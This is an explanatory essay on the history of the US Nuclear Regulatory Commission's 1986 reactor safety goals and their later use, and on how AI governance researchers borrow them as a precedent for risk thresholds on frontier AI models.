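# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals as a precedent for frontier AI risk thresholds

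## How the US set numerical safety goals for reactors, 1967 to 1986

In August 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants, adopted safety goals for how much risk a plant may add to the lives of people nearby. These goals often come up in debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, as an example of risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators of aircraft, ships and reactors already used such limits, while AI companies appeared to have none. They cited US nuclear regulators as a case in which risk thresholds help determine which safety measures are adequate.

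### Core damage, containment and reactor-years

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in fuel rods, which together form the core. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so cooling water must keep flowing long after a shutdown. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and may melt, which engineers call core damage. The last barrier between a damaged core and the public is the containment, a thick sealed building around the reactor. If the containment holds, a core can melt without harming anyone outside the plant, so a limit on core damage is different from a limit on deaths.

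Engineers state accident frequencies per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The United States had roughly 100 reactors in the late 1980s, so its fleet accumulated roughly 100 reactor-years each calendar year. If each reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the fleet would average about one core damage accident per century.

Nobody has run reactors long enough to count events this rare, so the figures come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An analyst starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree for each safety system traces the ways it could fail, down to single valves and pumps whose failure rates engineers can estimate from experience. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the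 paths that lead to an accident to get the accident frequency.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reproduces an early teaching example about a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks and any one of three parts that should shut off the gas also fails. If each part has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of a burst is about 1/100 times 3/100, or 3 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, which can be badly wrong because a fire or a manufacturing defect may cause several to fail at once. One such defect disabled the emergency shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

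### From Farmer's curve to Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, did not use numbers of this kind at first. It had designers assume that certain severe accidents would happen and show, using pessimistic values throughout, that the plant would withstand them. Its early attempts to estimate accident probabilities were discouraging. Wellock recounts that in the mid-1960s one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, while a second method gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

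In 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a molten core might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that before this discovery the industry had counted on containment to prevent any consequences from even the worst accident. Afterwards, the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, and for that it needed a number for the probability.

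F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical safety goal for reactors in 1967. He drew a curve on a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. Designs whose accidents fell beyond the curve would be too risky. Farmer believed that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to require an extra reduction in the frequency of the largest releases.

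American regulators soon had their own informal target of no more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a major accident per reactor-year, and a tenth of that for any single way it could happen. Even generations of operating experience would not be enough to check such figures, and experts disagreed widely. General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at 1 in 1,000.

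In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a more rigorous study of reactor accident risk. The commissioners hoped that the result would reassure the public. With nearly 60 experts and several million dollars, Rasmussen's team combined event trees and fault trees in the first full PRA of a nuclear plant, which the NRC published in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. The team found that accidents would usually have modest consequences, as the AEC had hoped. But its draft estimate of the frequency of an accident, 1 in 17,000, was almost 60 times the 1 in 1,000,000 that regulators had in mind. The main contributors were small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a common cause.

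Critics attacked the study's data and calculations, and above all a summary that compared its very uncertain estimates of reactor risk with well-measured risks such as air crashes. The NRC partly rejected the report in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve, which the operators misread, led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of event, a small leak made worse by human error, high among the risks. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped. The study's reputation recovered, though the accident supported its list of weak points much more than its overall risk estimate, which a single accident could hardly confirm.

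### The committee's proposal of 1980

A presidential commission on the accident told the NRC to make its aims clear, and the agency promised an explicit statement of its safety philosophy. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, had already recommended setting numerical goals in May 1979. The committee supplied a first trial set in October 1980. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, treats that set as the basis of everything that followed.

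For each kind of risk, the committee set an upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower number as the goal. It did this for dangerous states of the reactor, for the risk to the most exposed individual, and for the risk to society as a whole. The goal for a large-scale fuel melt, one of the dangerous reactor states, was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For the risk to society, the committee used coal power as its comparison. Pollution from a coal-fired plant was then estimated to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant produces in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, the committee set its upper limit for delayed cancer deaths at 10 and its goal at fewer than 2.

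The committee made the limits five times stricter for early deaths, those soon after an accident. It also raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2 to give disasters extra weight, as Farmer had done by bending his curve. One accident that killed 1,000 people therefore counted as nearly 4,000 "equivalent" deaths, while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each counted as 1,000.

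Under this scheme, the owner of a plant that met the goals would still have had to make further improvements if they were cheap enough. The provisional ceiling was $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each equivalent early death.

Others also proposed numerical goals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, wanted the yearly risk of death to the most exposed neighbour to be below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target 10,000 times lower, at 1 in 100 million. Solomon and Nelson (1982) assessed about 90 proposed safety criteria and goals in a June 1982 note for the research organisation RAND.

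### The drafts of 1982 and 1983

After two public workshops the NRC issued a draft in February 1982. It was simpler than the committee's scheme. The paired limits were gone, as was the exponent. In their place stood two goals in words and two numerical guidelines, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of sudden accidental death within 1 mile of a plant, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from cancer within 50 miles. Two supporting rules went with them. The chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and in weighing further improvements the NRC would value each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose; person-rems add up the doses of everyone exposed.)

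The NRC revised the draft in 1983 and began a two-year trial. The revision dropped the requirement that risks to society be "as low as reasonably achievable" and confined the $1,000 rule mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives. During the trial, the agency did not use the goals in licensing. Its staff instead checked whether the goals would have led to the same results in a few past decisions. They found that the goals generally would have, but that this depended on how one applied them and handled the uncertainties.

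In early 1986, the NRC had still not decided whether the final policy would contain numbers. Its staff did not want the policy to state the health limits separately. The Advisory Committee objected, and the commissioners sided with the committee.

### What the 1986 statement says

The Commission published its final statement in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster. It has two qualitative safety goals:

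- People should have enough protection from the consequences of plant operation that, as individuals, they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health".
- The risks to society from plant operation should be "comparable to or less than" those of making electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) serve to judge whether plants meet these goals:

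- For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of the combined risk of prompt death from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of death from cancer due to plant operation should not exceed 0.1% of the combined cancer risk from all other causes.

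For prompt death, "vicinity" means within 1 mile of the site boundary, where calculations showed the danger was greatest. If nobody lives that close, the analyst assumes somebody does. The distance for cancer is 10 miles, down from 50 in the drafts. The change made the objective harder to meet, because people farther from the plant receive smaller doses and including them lowers the average.

The background death rates turn these percentages into absolute limits. In round figures, an American's risk of dying in an accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of dying of cancer is 2 in 1,000 a year. One-thousandth of each gives:

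- prompt death: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million a year
- cancer death: 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in 1 million a year

Both limits apply to one person's risk of dying, not to the frequency of accidents. To calculate that risk from an accident frequency, an analyst needs to know how likely a neighbour is to die if the accident happens. If a plant's core melted once in 10,000 reactor-years and each melt gave the average neighbour a 1 in 200 chance of prompt death, the plant would be exactly at the first limit. A plant with the same core damage frequency but a better containment would be well below it.

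The Commission chose 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It considered the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

The Commission also told analysts to compare the objectives with mean estimates of risk. A small chance of a very high value can dominate a mean. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that an accident has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that its frequency is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 9,000, roughly eleven times the value they think most likely. The Commission still wanted analysts to examine the range of uncertainty, because experience of severe accidents was so scarce.

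The statement applies the cancer objective to a "population", but the number of people in that population does not affect whether a plant meets it. Where 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, about 200 die of cancer each year and the objective allows 0.2 more deaths. With 1 million people, it allows 2 more. The Advisory Committee had written in July 1985 that the objective limits individual risk and is not a societal goal at all. Frederick Bernthal, one of the commissioners, made the same objection in separate views attached to the final statement, remarking that a plant in New York's Central Park could still meet the standard. The objection seems right, because although the second qualitative goal covers risks to society, neither QHO measures the size of a disaster, which Farmer and the 1980 committee had both tried to do.

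### What the Commission left out

The drafts and the final text differ most in their supporting rules.

| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, 0.1% | within 1 mile | within 1 mile | within 1 mile |
| Cancer death, 0.1% | within 50 miles | within 50 miles | within 10 miles |
| Core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | yes | yes | dropped |
| $1,000 per person-rem | yes | mainly where a plant misses an objective | dropped |
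| Large release below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | no | no | proposed for study |

The Commission removed a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year before issuing the 1986 statement, although writers often say the statement included it. The limit had been in both drafts. In its place, the Commission promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not happen at a US plant. A separate decision in 1990 brought the figure back as a benchmark. Core damage frequency was still not a fundamental safety goal when the NRC (1998), in a staff paper, was considering its Advisory Committee's 1996 recommendation to make it one.

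The 1986 goals also exclude sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material. The NRC had excluded both in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and the 1986 statement gives the same reason. The Commission said it meant to keep these risks at their existing, very low level by other means. The goals therefore cover equipment failure and human error but not deliberate harm. This limits what AI policy can borrow from them, since cyberattacks and the acquisition of biological weapons are among the main dangers that Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to cover.

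The last row of the table was a proposal for the staff to examine: the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year. The statement did not define a large release, and the NRC later abandoned the guideline. It would have been demanding, because a plant at that frequency would only just reach the limit for prompt death even if every large release killed half the people within a mile.

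Bernthal and another commissioner, James Asselstine, concurred in the statement but thought it did not go far enough. Asselstine wanted the Commission to adopt the large-release guideline immediately, along with a rule that containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. He complained that the industry was citing its containments to distance itself from Chernobyl, while neither the industry nor the Commission would commit to a level of performance for them. Bernthal wanted to tell the public that the country should expect no more than one severe core damage accident in 100 years, and no more than one with substantial off-site damage in 1,000 years. For about 100 reactors, the first figure works out to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the same number his colleagues had just removed.

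The Commission said that the goals did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told later commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation". In 1986 the staff did not yet have instructions for judging a plant or a rule against the goals, and the Commission left approval of that guidance for later.

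## How the NRC has used the goals, 1987 to 2026

In January 1987 the NRC's staff proposed a way to apply the new goals, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) judged it unsuitable and offered its own plan in May. Under the ACRS plan, the staff would use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were good enough, rather than to judge particular plants. Risk estimates for individual plants would continue, but they would serve as a sample for testing the regulations. According to the NRC's 2025 history, the Commission backed this plan in November 1987.

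### The hierarchy and the decision of June 1990

The committee also arranged the goals in four levels, running from general aims down to figures that an engineer can calculate for a plant.

| Level | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two qualitative goals | none |
| 2 | The two QHOs | 5 in 10 million a year (prompt death); 2 in 1 million a year (cancer death) |
| 3 | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
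| 4 | Core damage, and failure of the containment once the core is damaged | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; 1 in 10 |

The committee wanted the bottom level to also include a measure of how well a plant is run, because risk analyses of the time dealt mainly with design, but it had no such measure to offer. The commissioners later agreed that good operation was vital to safety but said nobody could quantify it in the same way.

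On 15 June 1990 the Commission brought back the core damage figure it had dropped in 1986, but only as guidance. It called a core damage frequency (CDF) of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations that aim to prevent accidents. For the next generation of reactor designs, it also accepted the 1 in 10 figure for containment failure. It refused to make such numbers licensing requirements because the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) were still too uncertain.

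Later that month, the Commission declined to adopt a stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 for advanced designs. Manufacturers had already chosen that target themselves. The Commission applauded them but said it would not turn an industry's design objectives into new requirements.

The 1990 decision also kept the goals separate from adequate protection, the legal standard that a US reactor must meet. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not define the term, and the Commission described it as a case-by-case finding about a plant and its site. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with NRC regulations, but the agency can order further protections if a new hazard is discovered. The committee had proposed an indirect link, under which the regulations would count as adequate if the plants licensed under them, taken as a class, met the safety goals. The Commission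 saw no need to include any such link in its policy.

A plant can therefore miss the benchmark and keep its licence. In a 1997 memo attached to Callan (1998), *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, noted that several operating plants exceeded 1 in 10,000 by their owners' estimates. Jackson gave this as an argument against making the benchmark a fundamental goal, but also noted, as an argument in favour, that the agency was already treating it as one.

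### From core damage to a neighbour's risk of death

Comparing a plant directly with the QHOs requires estimating where the wind would carry radioactivity after an accident, who would evacuate in time and how many of those exposed would die. Each estimate adds uncertainty, and the plant's owner controls few of the factors involved. The NRC therefore uses surrogates, which are figures for earlier stages of an accident that imply the health objectives are met.

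One of them is the large early release frequency (LERF), a term that the industry's Electric Power Research Institute introduced in 1995. The NRC's staff defined such a release as a significant, unmitigated one that happens before people nearby can be evacuated, so that some of them might die promptly. The two figures at the bottom of the hierarchy combine to give its limit:

- core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year
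- containment failure, given core damage: 1 in 10
- release: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year

Since some containment failures happen late, after an evacuation, the LERF of a plant that meets both figures should be no higher than this.

The NRC's staff chose a LERF of 1 in 100,000 because existing PRAs suggested that a plant at that level would meet the prompt-death objective without a needlessly large margin. The objective, 5 in 10 million, is one-twentieth of that LERF, so the plant meets it as long as a large early release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death. CDF can stand in for the cancer objective in the same way, as long as a core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer.

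The 1990 benchmark, an unofficial surrogate for the QHOs, is much stricter than they are on accident prevention. In 1996 the committee calculated that the QHOs alone could permit a CDF above 1 in 1,000 per year, since a strong containment protects the neighbours even when the core melts. A fleet of 100 such reactors would average at least one core damage accident every ten years. The benchmark rules out such a fleet, although every plant in it could meet the QHOs.

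The large-release guideline had the opposite problem. The staff first defined a large release as one that could promptly kill someone off-site, then spent several years trying to turn this into a quantity of radioactivity. In 1993 the staff reported that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs. For example, if a release that killed 1 in 1,000 of the people within a mile happened as often as the guideline allowed, each neighbour's risk would still be 500 times below the QHO limit. The committee added that a definition loose enough to match the QHOs would be redundant. The Commission ended the work in June 1993.

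### Two practical uses

The NRC uses these figures when it considers a new requirement for existing plants, which it calls a backfit. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) described three possible outcomes. If adequate protection depends on the change, the NRC must require it. If not, the NRC may still require it if it increases safety substantially and the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC cannot require a change that passes neither test.

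The NRC staff uses the safety goals to help decide what counts as substantial. Under guidelines issued in 1995, the staff estimates how much a proposal would lower a plant's mean CDF. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is clearly substantial. Smaller reductions are less clearly so, and the staff examines a proposal more closely if the containment has more than a 1 in 10 chance of failing early after core damage. Only proposals that pass this screen receive a full cost-benefit analysis.

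Used this way, the goals restrain the regulator as well as the industry. The Commission told its staff in 1990 that the goals define "how safe is safe enough" and how far staff should go in proposing improvements. People who cite the goals as a limit on companies tend to miss that, when a plant already meets them, they mostly give the NRC a reason not to ask for further improvements.

The other use is in judging changes that an owner wants to make to a plant's licence, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC set out the method in 1998 in Regulatory Guide 1.174. If a plant's CDF is above 1 in 10,000 or its LERF is above 1 in 100,000, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that reduce risk or leave it the same. Below those figures, the NRC may allow changes that increase risk slightly, as long as the plant keeps several independent layers of protection (known as defence in depth).

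At a public workshop in November 1999, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and doubted that PRAs were valid. The worry about relaxation was reasonable, since the guide does allow some. Whether that makes plants less safe overall depends on how good the PRAs are.

### Failed attempts to revise the policy

By 2000 the agency was relying on numbers that were not in its policy statement. Travers, then the NRC's executive director, proposed adding the CDF and LERF figures as subsidiary goals and deleting the abandoned large-release guideline. He also wanted to make the Commission's aim of preventing severe core damage a third qualitative goal, and to state that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. Industry representatives objected to making the subsidiary figures fundamental, saying this would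 amount to a new and much more conservative safety goal.

In June 2000 the Commission accepted most of the package but rejected the third qualitative goal and the environmental wording. It also told the staff to state that the goals are "goals" and not limits, which Travers did in the draft of January 2001. The Commission then declined to issue that draft. It preferred to make a larger revision once its other work on risk-based regulation had advanced, but never did. The policy still contains the large-release guideline of 1986, which nobody managed to define, and still lacks the two figures that the NRC uses most.

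The goals also did not cover land contamination. In 1997 the NRC's staff noted that Chernobyl had shown how much harm such contamination could do to society, but in 2000 they advised against adding a goal for it because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak.

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 reopened the question. An earthquake and tsunami disabled cooling at three Japanese reactors, and their cores melted. Nobody died promptly from radiation, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Such an accident would not count against the prompt-death objective. In 2012 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners three options: do nothing, update the guidance on costs and benefits, or explore broader changes, which might include a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The committee favoured exploring broader changes, though three of its members disagreed.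 In March 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance, and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection.

### The benchmark against experience

A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies a much higher risk for a country with many reactors than for a single reactor. If 100 reactors were at this benchmark, the chance of at least one core damage accident would be about 1% a year, or about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99^20). At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one large early release over the same 20 years would be about 2%.

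US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years and had one severe core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, excluding the 1966 partial melt at Fermi 1, an early prototype in Michigan. That is two and a half times the benchmark rate, but a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have had about a one in three chance of at least one accident by now. The record therefore can't show whether the fleet meets the benchmark. One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any true rate between roughly one in 700 reactor-years and one in 160,000.

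The world total is larger, at roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at the benchmark rate one would expect two core-damage accidents in that time. The actual number depends on what is counted. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima make five melted cores, or 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives three, or about 1 in 7,000. Adding Fermi 1 and the partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 would bring the number of damaged cores to eight, or 1 in 2,500. All of these rates are worse than the benchmark, though by less than a factor of five, and they mix very different eras and designs, including Chernobyl's, a type that no US utility has ever operated.

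Critics of PRA expect its estimates to be too low because an analyst can only add up the accidents that somebody has thought of. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, point out that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. In 1987 the Advisory Committee listed "inevitable incompleteness" among the reasons why nobody could calculate precise values of risk. In 1996 it added that the models omit some features of a plant, such as the way its organisation works. Analysing each reactor by itself would also miss accidents in which a single event disables several reactors, as one wave disabled three at Fukushima.

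The committee still defended PRA, arguing in 1987 that the NRC and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with PRA and the goals than without them, as long as the regulations left enough margin for error. This argument strongly supports using PRA to find a plant's weak points or compare two designs, where many errors affect both sides equally. It gives much weaker support to a claim that a given plant is below 1 in 10,000. The Commission seems to have taken much the same view in 1990, when it kept the number but refused to make it binding.

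### Reform in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions. The NRC was already working on a licensing framework for reactors of any type, which Congress had asked for in 2019. It issued the framework on 25 March 2026 as Part 53, an optional alternative to the older rules (NRC, 2026).

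Early drafts of Part 53 would have made the QHOs a legal requirement, but in 2024 the Commission had its staff take them out. Under the final rule, an applicant must propose a measure of the plant's overall risk (a "comprehensive risk metric") and an objective for it to meet. In its reply to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that the QHOs are one acceptable choice and that applicants may propose others. CDF and LERF are also options, but they do not suit every design. In some molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning.

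Commenters disagreed about whether the rule should include the QHOs. One wanted them included because they put human health above efficiency. Another wanted to drop them for any plant whose worst postulated accident would give a dose below 1 rem at the site boundary. A third pointed out that the NRC had needed many years to develop its own metrics, and thought it unrealistic to expect an applicant to develop one and get it approved within a single application. That commenter predicted that applicants would use the QHOs instead, which seems likely because the NRC has already approved them. The agency replied that it was preparing guidance, and it took comments on a draft guide until September 2026. It also repeated that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

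In July 2026 the NRC proposed broader changes that would give the old benchmark a firmer role. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes how they would work. The changes would affect the rule on which alterations an owner may make without asking the NRC first. An owner could use a PRA to justify an alteration if it met these conditions:

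- CDF rises by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, and LERF by less than 5 in 100 million.
- The plant's total CDF stays below 1 in 10,000, and its total LERF below 1 in 100,000.
- The plant keeps adequate defence in depth and safety margins.

Each alteration could add risk equal to as much as 0.5% of the benchmark, so 200 of them could add as much as the whole benchmark. The limits on the totals are therefore essential, and they depend on the PRA estimating the plant's absolute risk correctly, which is the use of PRA that experience supports least. The committee acknowledged that the quality of the PRA would matter, but considered the method much more mature than when the rule was first applied. It supported the proposals overall, but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities and that the speed of the work could leave contradictions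 in the rules.

The same proposals also use 1 in 10,000 as a threshold for the frequency of initiating events, which are events that can start an accident, such as a pipe break. Draft guidance would require the most conservative safety analysis for initiating events at least that frequent, and would generally excuse applicants from analysing those rarer than 1 in 1,000,000. Most initiating events do not lead to core damage.

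The committee's role is shrinking. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would put the committee's expertise where it matters most.

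Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf see the reforms as a response to pressure from AI companies that want electricity quickly. They argue that an alleged AI arms race with other countries is being used to justify weakening long-established safety thresholds without a tested replacement and reducing the independence of nuclear regulators. They also see a conflict of interest where AI companies invest in the firms that will power their data centres.

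Their main concern is with two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion. The "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle requires operators to reduce doses even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the ALARA language but keep the dose limits, which rest on the linear model, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The proposal therefore confirms their concern about ALARA but not about the linear model. The linear model matters more for the safety goals, because estimates of cancer deaths far from a plant depend heavily on how one counts small doses. If the NRC gave up the model, a plant's estimated risk could fall further below the cancer objective even though the plant was no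 safer.

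## How AI governance researchers took up the precedent, 2024 to 2026

By June 2024, when Koessler and colleagues published their paper, several AI companies had announced what they would do if a model became too dangerous. Most relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A common example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

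Governments have also used compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation goes into training a model. Developers know this figure in advance, but it is a poor guide to risk, so it is mainly useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly set how much risk is too much. A common scale also lets a company compare different dangers and put the most resources into the largest. Risk thresholds can reflect facts that a test of the model leaves out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. A limit that a company publishes in advance is also harder to relax quietly.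 Someone other than the company can decide how much risk is tolerable if that decision is kept separate from how to stay below the limit. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to make that decision.

The main drawback of numerical risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company that has to stay below a threshold has a motive to produce low estimates, and a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because it requires deciding how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of AI.

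Koessler and colleagues distinguished two ways of using a risk threshold. In direct use, a company estimates a model's risk, compares it with the threshold and decides whether to go ahead. In indirect use, the company works out from the threshold which capabilities would be too dangerous under given safeguards, then tests its models for those capabilities. They recommended indirect use for the time being, with companies using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They added that risk thresholds could inform decisions more directly if risk estimates improved.

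### What they took from the NRC

Koessler and colleagues used the NRC as their example of indirect use, because its tolerable level of risk guides which safeguards a plant must have. The comparison is a good one, since the Commission used its goals to judge its regulations and refused to license plants by them. They also drew on the NRC to illustrate consulting the public, comparing a technology's risk with that of an alternative (coal power) and choosing the geographic area in which to measure risk. They cited the 1983 trial version of the goals, whose 50-mile radius for the cancer objective became 10 miles in 1986. This doesn't affect their argument, but anyone borrowing the figures should use the later ones.

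A capability threshold serves roughly the same purpose as a reactor's large early release frequency, which is to stand in for a risk of harm that is difficult to calculate. But a capability test only shows what a model can do. To get how often something goes wrong, which a release frequency already measures, we need a separate estimate of how many people will try to misuse the model and how often they will succeed.

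### An invented example

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a large city. All the numbers here are illustrative. The risk model assumes that:

- 20 criminal groups a year will attempt such an attack, with or without AI.
- The model's safeguards stop 9 out of 10 groups from getting its help, so 2 groups a year get it.
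- An attack has four stages, and a group without AI has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000.

The two groups that get help may add 1 in 1,000 between them, or 5 in 10,000 each. Each group already had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so its tolerable chance is 6 in 10,000. If the model helps only with writing the malicious code, one of the four stages, a group would reach this level once its chance of completing that stage rose from 10% to 60% (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0006).

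The capability threshold is therefore a 60% success rate at writing the code. The company can test this by giving the model to volunteers with the skills of a typical criminal group. If more than 60% of them succeed, the company must strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in the assumptions | Highest tolerable success rate |
|---|---|
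| None | 60% |
| 200 groups try each year, instead of 20 | 15% |
| The model helps equally with two stages | about 24% at each |
| Safeguards stop 99 groups out of 100 | no limit needed at this stage |

Results from the volunteers can't show how many groups will try, and a tenfold error in that number moves the threshold from 60% to 15%. The calculation still has some value because it shows the extent to which better safeguards can offset greater capability. A capability threshold set without a risk model rests on similar but unstated assumptions.

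### Objections to estimating the risk

Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI developers and researchers at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The OECD's account of the meeting, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, includes a warning to "beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that general-purpose systems can do harm in so many ways that the risk is hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

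History partly supports that reply. Estimates of reactor risk in the 1960s differed by many orders of magnitude, and the US had seen only one severe accident at a commercial plant when the NRC adopted its goals. But Rasmussen's team could build its estimate from the failure rates of valves and pumps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an AI model has no comparable blueprint, because its internal structure is produced by training, not design.

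The NRC also relied much less on its risk estimates. A large body of engineering rules already determined whether a plant could operate, so an error in the estimated risk would not by itself put an unsafe reactor into service. AI has few such rules, so an error would matter far more if a risk threshold were the main barrier to releasing a dangerous model. The nuclear precedent therefore supports setting a numerical target under great uncertainty, but it doesn't support clearing a model for release because its estimated risk is below the target.

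Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, which is why the NRC left sabotage out of its goals. Unlike equipment failures, attackers seek out a system's weakest point, and a technique that defeats a model's safeguards can spread to other attackers within days. Estimates are more plausible for cybercrime, which is common, than for biological attacks, which are very rare.

AI also has no site boundary. The NRC limits each person's risk of prompt death to 5 in 10 million a year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, that allows one death every 2,000 years on average. Applied to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the same limit would allow 170 deaths a year. It would also allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that killed 17 million, because the average number of deaths is the same. A limit on AI risk would need to restrict the size of disasters as well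 as the risk to each person, as Farmer's curve did and the 1986 goals did not.

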